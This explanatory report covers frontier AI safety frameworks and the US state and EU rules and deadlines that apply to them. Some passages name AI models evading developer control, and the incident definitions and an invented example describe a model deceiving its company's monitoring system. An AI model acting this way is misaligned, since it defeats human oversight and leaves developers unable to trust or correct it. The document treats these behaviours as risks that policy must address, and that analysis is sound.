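# The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers and the US and EU deadlines they face

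## What a frontier safety framework is and who has published one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, damaging cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed within eight months, and Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI came later. The frameworks were voluntary at first. Since 2025, laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have required such documents by fixed dates, and some developers now keep one framework for themselves and another for regulators.

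### The if-then logic

Under most frameworks, if a model proves able to do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must put specific protections in place before training it further or releasing it. Anthropic's approach to biological weapons is an example.

A model might help someone with a little scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that they could not make alone. Anthropic set a capability threshold for this risk, meaning a described level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, reproduces the wording from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such weapons.

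To test its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much it helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the ones now in use. Classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges, though vetted users can get exemptions. Testers and bounty hunters keep looking for ways around the blocks, and security controls protect the model from theft.

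The last step is deciding whether a model goes ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is good enough and decide whether the model goes ahead.

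An advantage of this design is that nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. The developer sets the trigger in advance and adds heavy protection only when a model needs it. Anthropic (2026) calls this kind of governance "proportional" on the web page where it logs changes to the policy. The weakness is that a test that misses the ability won't trigger the safeguards.

In 2026, OpenAI publicly went through this sequence with a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's framework has two levels. In the passages that METR reproduces, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that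 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as a result.

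The newest frameworks still define the "if" fairly clearly, but the "then" has become less specific. Anthropic now writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument, made at the time, that the risk is under control. It also separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may likewise choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level. Readers can therefore know that a threshold exists without knowing what the developer will have to do when a model crosses it.

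### Terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability through tools, prompting or further training. A model that fails when testers ask it once may succeed when they let it reason step by step and keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used these two techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

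Safeguards are measures to keep a model from being misused, being stolen, or acting against its developer's intent. Google DeepMind sorts them into deployment mitigations, such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse harmful requests, and security mitigations, which protect the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief may also be able to remove the protections the developer trained in, which is why nearly every framework covers security separately.

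Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. It matters more for some dangers than for others. Google DeepMind requires deployment mitigations against misuse only for external release, because it believes ordinary staff controls deal with insiders. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also requires deployment mitigations for high-risk internal uses.

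Two measures of risk recur in the decisions. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk already posed by other available models. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if a rival's equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind lists that comparison among the factors it may consider before a release. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small.

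In the US state laws, catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Anthropic uses the same phrase for something more extreme, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and states in a footnote that it is not following any statutory definition. The EU's AI Act uses systemic risk to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

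Legislators identify the models they want to regulate by training compute, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The state laws define a large frontier developer as a company above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and such a company has the most extensive duties. One is to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers often meet that duty with a system card, a description of tests and safeguards that many already published with each model.

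### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR dates the idea of a frontier safety framework to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required protections. GovAI notes that it also included procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and keeping the policy up to date. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which described how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the first version of the company's framework to 17 May 2024. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this made Google DeepMind the third frontier company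 with a framework.

The same month, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and so promised to publish documents of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, nineteen months after the summit, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing METR could count. Still, the number of publishers had risen from three to twelve, and for most of that time no law required them to publish.

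Early on, the companies influenced the legislators. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legal deadlines may explain later versions of the frameworks, but they are a poor explanation for the first three, which came out before any of these duties applied.

### The documents in force

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework has gone through four. The table lists the latest texts. The entries for Meta and xAI are the most likely to be out of date because they come from METR's December 2025 list, which is older than the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts.

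| Developer | Document | Version and date | Voluntary or written for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Voluntary, though it may meet some legal duties |
| Anthropic | Compliance framework for SB 53 | In place by April 2026 | Written for California's law |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Written around California's law and the EU Code of Practice |
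| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The company's own protocols; the overview names no law as their basis |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 | Voluntary |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 | Voluntary |

In its post introducing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework aligns the relevant parts of the older one with legal requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later.

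Anthropic splits its documents in a similar way. It wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the few dangers it considers gravest, and it covers legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate compliance frameworks. Google DeepMind's April text already links to the compliance framework for SB 53.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's position on AI legislation. Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, this would matter because California requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not have the same force.

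### Other publishers, and companies with no framework

The remaining seven companies on METR's list are Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and the American coding start-up Magic. Microsoft's document is called the Frontier Governance Framework, the same title that OpenAI later gave its compliance document. Amazon's is the Frontier Model Safety Framework, and NVIDIA's is the Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

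Not all of the listed frameworks follow the if-then logic. METR checked the twelve documents for nine elements and found that three documents, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds. Nine documents contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Combining METR's tallies shows that only six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon lacked only the conditions for halting development. xAI lacked those conditions, a stated intention to draw out a model's full ability in testing, and a timetable for evaluations. It also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

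The frameworks vary as much in subject matter. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but far from the mass-casualty scenarios that Anthropic's focuses on. METR's tallies record whether an element is present but give little indication of how demanding it is. They also cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

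In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no framework from Mistral in France or from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. All four have released models whose weights anyone can download. The lack of frameworks at these companies can affect decisions at companies that have them. When Google DeepMind judges the risk of a release, it may consider, among other factors, what other publicly available models can already do and how well their makers have protected them.

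## What the laws of California, New York and Illinois require, and from when

California was the first state to turn this voluntary practice into a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties don't apply until 1 January 2028. The three laws share most of their wording, so most of what follows about California also applies to the other two.

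SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a working group to draft a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry best practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently. They made publishing a framework compulsory but did not write their own safety standard.

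### Who the California law covers

Coverage depends first on training compute. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model or has started a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold, so its duties can begin before the model exists.

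Under the act, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company qualifies. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

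By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update these definitions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

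- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums, the combined losses would not count, however large, because the harm must come from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. As worded, the second item would also exclude a cyberattack in which human hackers closely supervised the model. The unguided hacking ability that OpenAI found in Astra is much closer to what the legislature described.

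The act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A third exclusion covers information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot claim it by showing that rival models already give out the same information.

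### What the framework must contain

A large frontier developer must publish on its website a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
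4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
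9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer only has to describe its approach to each of the ten matters. The act sets no capability threshold, prescribes no test and requires no particular safeguard. It also doesn't require the developer to say when it would halt deployment or development.

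The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could act under a new rule for up to a month before the public sees it. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

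### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework also breaks the law, and California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. When frameworks were purely voluntary, a developer that broke its own mainly risked damage to its reputation.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its own safety framework, without having to show that anyone was harmed. For example, a company's framework might say that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. SB 53 does not itself require that test, but the company can be sued if it releases a model without it.

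This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a court can more easily find that a company broke a precise promise. The Attorney General would struggle to prove that a company broke a commitment worded like xAI's "may utilize". A company can also lawfully withdraw a promise by changing its framework and publishing its reasons.

The act also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban covers statements outside the documents that the act requires. If a company claimed in a voluntary policy to be using a safeguard that it did not use, the claim could be a violation even if its compliance framework never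 mentioned the safeguard. A sincere plan that the company later dropped would be harder to challenge. This matters for Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep both voluntary and legal documents.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size, since one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large. The act does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether leaving out a promised safeguard for six months would be one violation or many. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and the clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

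### What developers must report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The basic report does not cover severe risk, but a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

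California requires a transparency report only for models that a developer deploys, which means making them available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no report, and giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company says in public.

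Critical safety incidents have their own deadline. A developer must report one to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident is critical if it falls into one of these groups:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
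- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can occur before any damage is done. If a thief copied the weights of a highly capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it unless the theft led to injury or a catastrophe. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming those involved.

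The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, a frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update each person who uses it every month. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except that a report does not go to any officer or director it accuses.

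Employees can sue without the Attorney General. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. California's general whistleblower law still covers staff in other jobs.

### What New York changes

New York's legislature rewrote its law before it took effect, so commentary from around the end of 2025 may describe provisions that no longer exist. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the main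 article with one modelled closely on California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A one-line answer that might satisfy California's law would be harder to defend under New York's.

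The time limit for incident reports falls to 72 hours. It starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger remains in place.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and pay a share of the state's costs. The state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

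These statements go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also receives the incident reports. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote of the legislature, whereas SB 53 gives no California agency such a general power. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement.

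Penalties under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour limit and disclosure statement. It adds a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer complies with the act's framework and transparency duties.

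Under the Illinois act, large developers need a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and must renew it every year. The whistleblower and incident reporting rules also start then, since the act gives them no later date. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, says they start in 2028. The act sets that date for the framework and the audit but gives none for the reports, so the plainer reading is that at least the basic report is due from 1 January 2027. The due date for the risk summaries is harder to determine, because they describe assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. For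 a company that already publishes these reports for California, the main change will be Illinois's requirement for a machine-readable format.

In September 2026, California's governor also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verifiers and auditors of AI. The table covers only the three frontier safety laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
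| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed yearly |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
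| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

### A worked example

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025, offers it in all three states, and plans to release a successor on 1 March 2027. Alder earned $2 billion a year in 2025 and 2026, while Birch, which has no affiliates, earned $120 million a year.

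California has required Alder to have a framework since 1 January 2026. From 1 January 2027, the framework must also be detailed enough to meet New York's law, and Alder needs disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. When Alder releases the new model on 1 March, it also publishes a transparency report that includes risk summaries. Every three months, it sends the states summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

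At noon on 10 March, Alder's engineers discover that the new model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Alder must report this to New York and Illinois by noon on 13 March, and to California by 25 March. If it rewrites part of its framework on 1 April, it must publish the new text and its reasons by 1 May. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois framework duty applies and Alder must hire an auditor every year.

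Birch has far fewer duties than Alder. On 1 March 2027 it publishes the basic report, which need not mention severe risks. It does not have to write a framework, file a disclosure statement, report on internal use or hire an auditor. If it discovered the same deception on 10 March, however, it would face the same reporting deadlines as Alder. It must also follow the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois and tell the employees they cover about their rights. If Birch missed an incident deadline, it would break all three laws, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

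Now suppose that Birch's revenue rises to $600 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a framework in all three states, with no grace period. The Illinois audit duty begins 90 days later, on 31 March 2028. In practice, Birch would have to write its framework during 2027, before knowing for certain that it would need one.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

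Congress could still pre-empt these state laws, meaning that federal law would take precedence over them, but it has so far refused. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then pressed for pre-emption in the annual defence bill. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reported that several Republicans opposed this as federal overreach, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that this attempt also failed.

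President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. The main objection, which Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center makes in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

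The order has had limited results. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that the task force existed but the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws had stalled. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard in a legislative framework that did not itself pre-empt any state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Justice Department and xAI had both sued over that act, which is not a frontier safety law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, so the litigation did not test the legal theory behind the order. The three frontier laws still stand.

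The most serious proposal in Congress would copy much of what the states require. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a definition of catastrophic risk close to the states'. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says the bill would require published frameworks and independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics quoted by Tech Times saw little difference between federalizing those laws and abolishing them.

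The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined package might reach a floor vote in December. The pre-emption clause was also changing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November under which the federal rules would become a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force.

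If the federal bill kept the June draft's 15-day limit for incident reports, New York's 72-hour rule would presumably survive, while the bill's six-monthly audit might replace Illinois's yearly one. But somebody would have to decide which law protects people more, and the full revised text was still unpublished at the end of November. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers.

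The case for a single national law is that following many different ones is costly. Reason argues that large companies can afford the lawyers and start-ups cannot. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, also warned of conflicting requirements and definitions at a panel on 1 December. This argument is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. The frontier laws' heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's act as harmonising with California's instead of adding to a patchwork.

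State laws could become less uniform as more states legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and New York's new office can add requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia, a Republican, as saying of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia is less hostile to a federal frontier law than this suggests, because he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as children's online safety with the states.

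In May 2026, National Law Review described reports that the White House was considering a rule requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a voluntary accord in September covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it does not displace the companies' duties under state law, and no attorney general can sue a company for breaking it.

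## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require, and from when

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers than the American state laws and requires more of them, but it gives the public less to read. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce their models' systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. The requirement to have a frontier safety framework comes from the Code of Practice rather than the Act itself. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

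### How a model comes under the rules

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also belongs if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

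The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue threshold. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold it in Europe would have to follow these rules, but SB 53 would not apply to it. Birch, the invented company whose $120 million in revenue exempts it from most of California's duties, would get no such exemption in the EU.

Compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

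The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so the notice will often be due before the model is finished. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must be based on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

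The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all the models in the class and keep it up to date.

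The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, including the US (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Internal deployment is harder to classify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that used a new model internally for months before release could argue that it was still developing the model.

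### The three dates, and what the Omnibus left alone

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original timetable. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which deals with fines. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the Commission's powers to supervise model providers also began then, so for a year companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce.

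The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Many of these models will probably be out of use by then, because developers replace their leading models so often.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, so it would be easy to assume that it also postponed the rules for general-purpose models. It did not, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear:

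- In Article 111, the Omnibus replaces paragraph 2 and adds paragraph 4. The deadline for older models is in paragraph 3.
- In Article 113, it replaces points (a) and (c) and adds point (d). The starting date for the duties on general-purpose models, and the exception for fines, are in point (b).
- It does not amend Article 101.

All three dates therefore stand. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

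The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model providers, more authority over finished products. The office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, it can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it. The Omnibus requires that the office have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

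### What the Code asks for

Under Article 55 of the Act, the main duties of providers of these models are to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

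This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost. Unlike the state laws, it does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover the many small losses from fraud that SB 53 does not.

These duties specify little about what a company should do day to day. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details in its safety and security chapter. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose models.

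#### The framework

A company that signs the chapter must write a safety and security framework and share it with the AI Office. According to METR's summary, the framework must describe how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks, how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who is responsible. The company must follow the framework and update it as appropriate.

Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so from that point companies that already had covered models had to provide the AI Office with a framework. In practice, a company releasing its first covered model needs a framework before the release, because it must first send the AI Office a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable, and it can hardly do that without having decided how to judge what is acceptable.

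#### The four risks

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no equivalent of harmful manipulation, and they count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The Code's cyber offence category has no such limit, so a developer must also consider how much its model would help skilled hackers who direct the attack themselves.

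#### The model report

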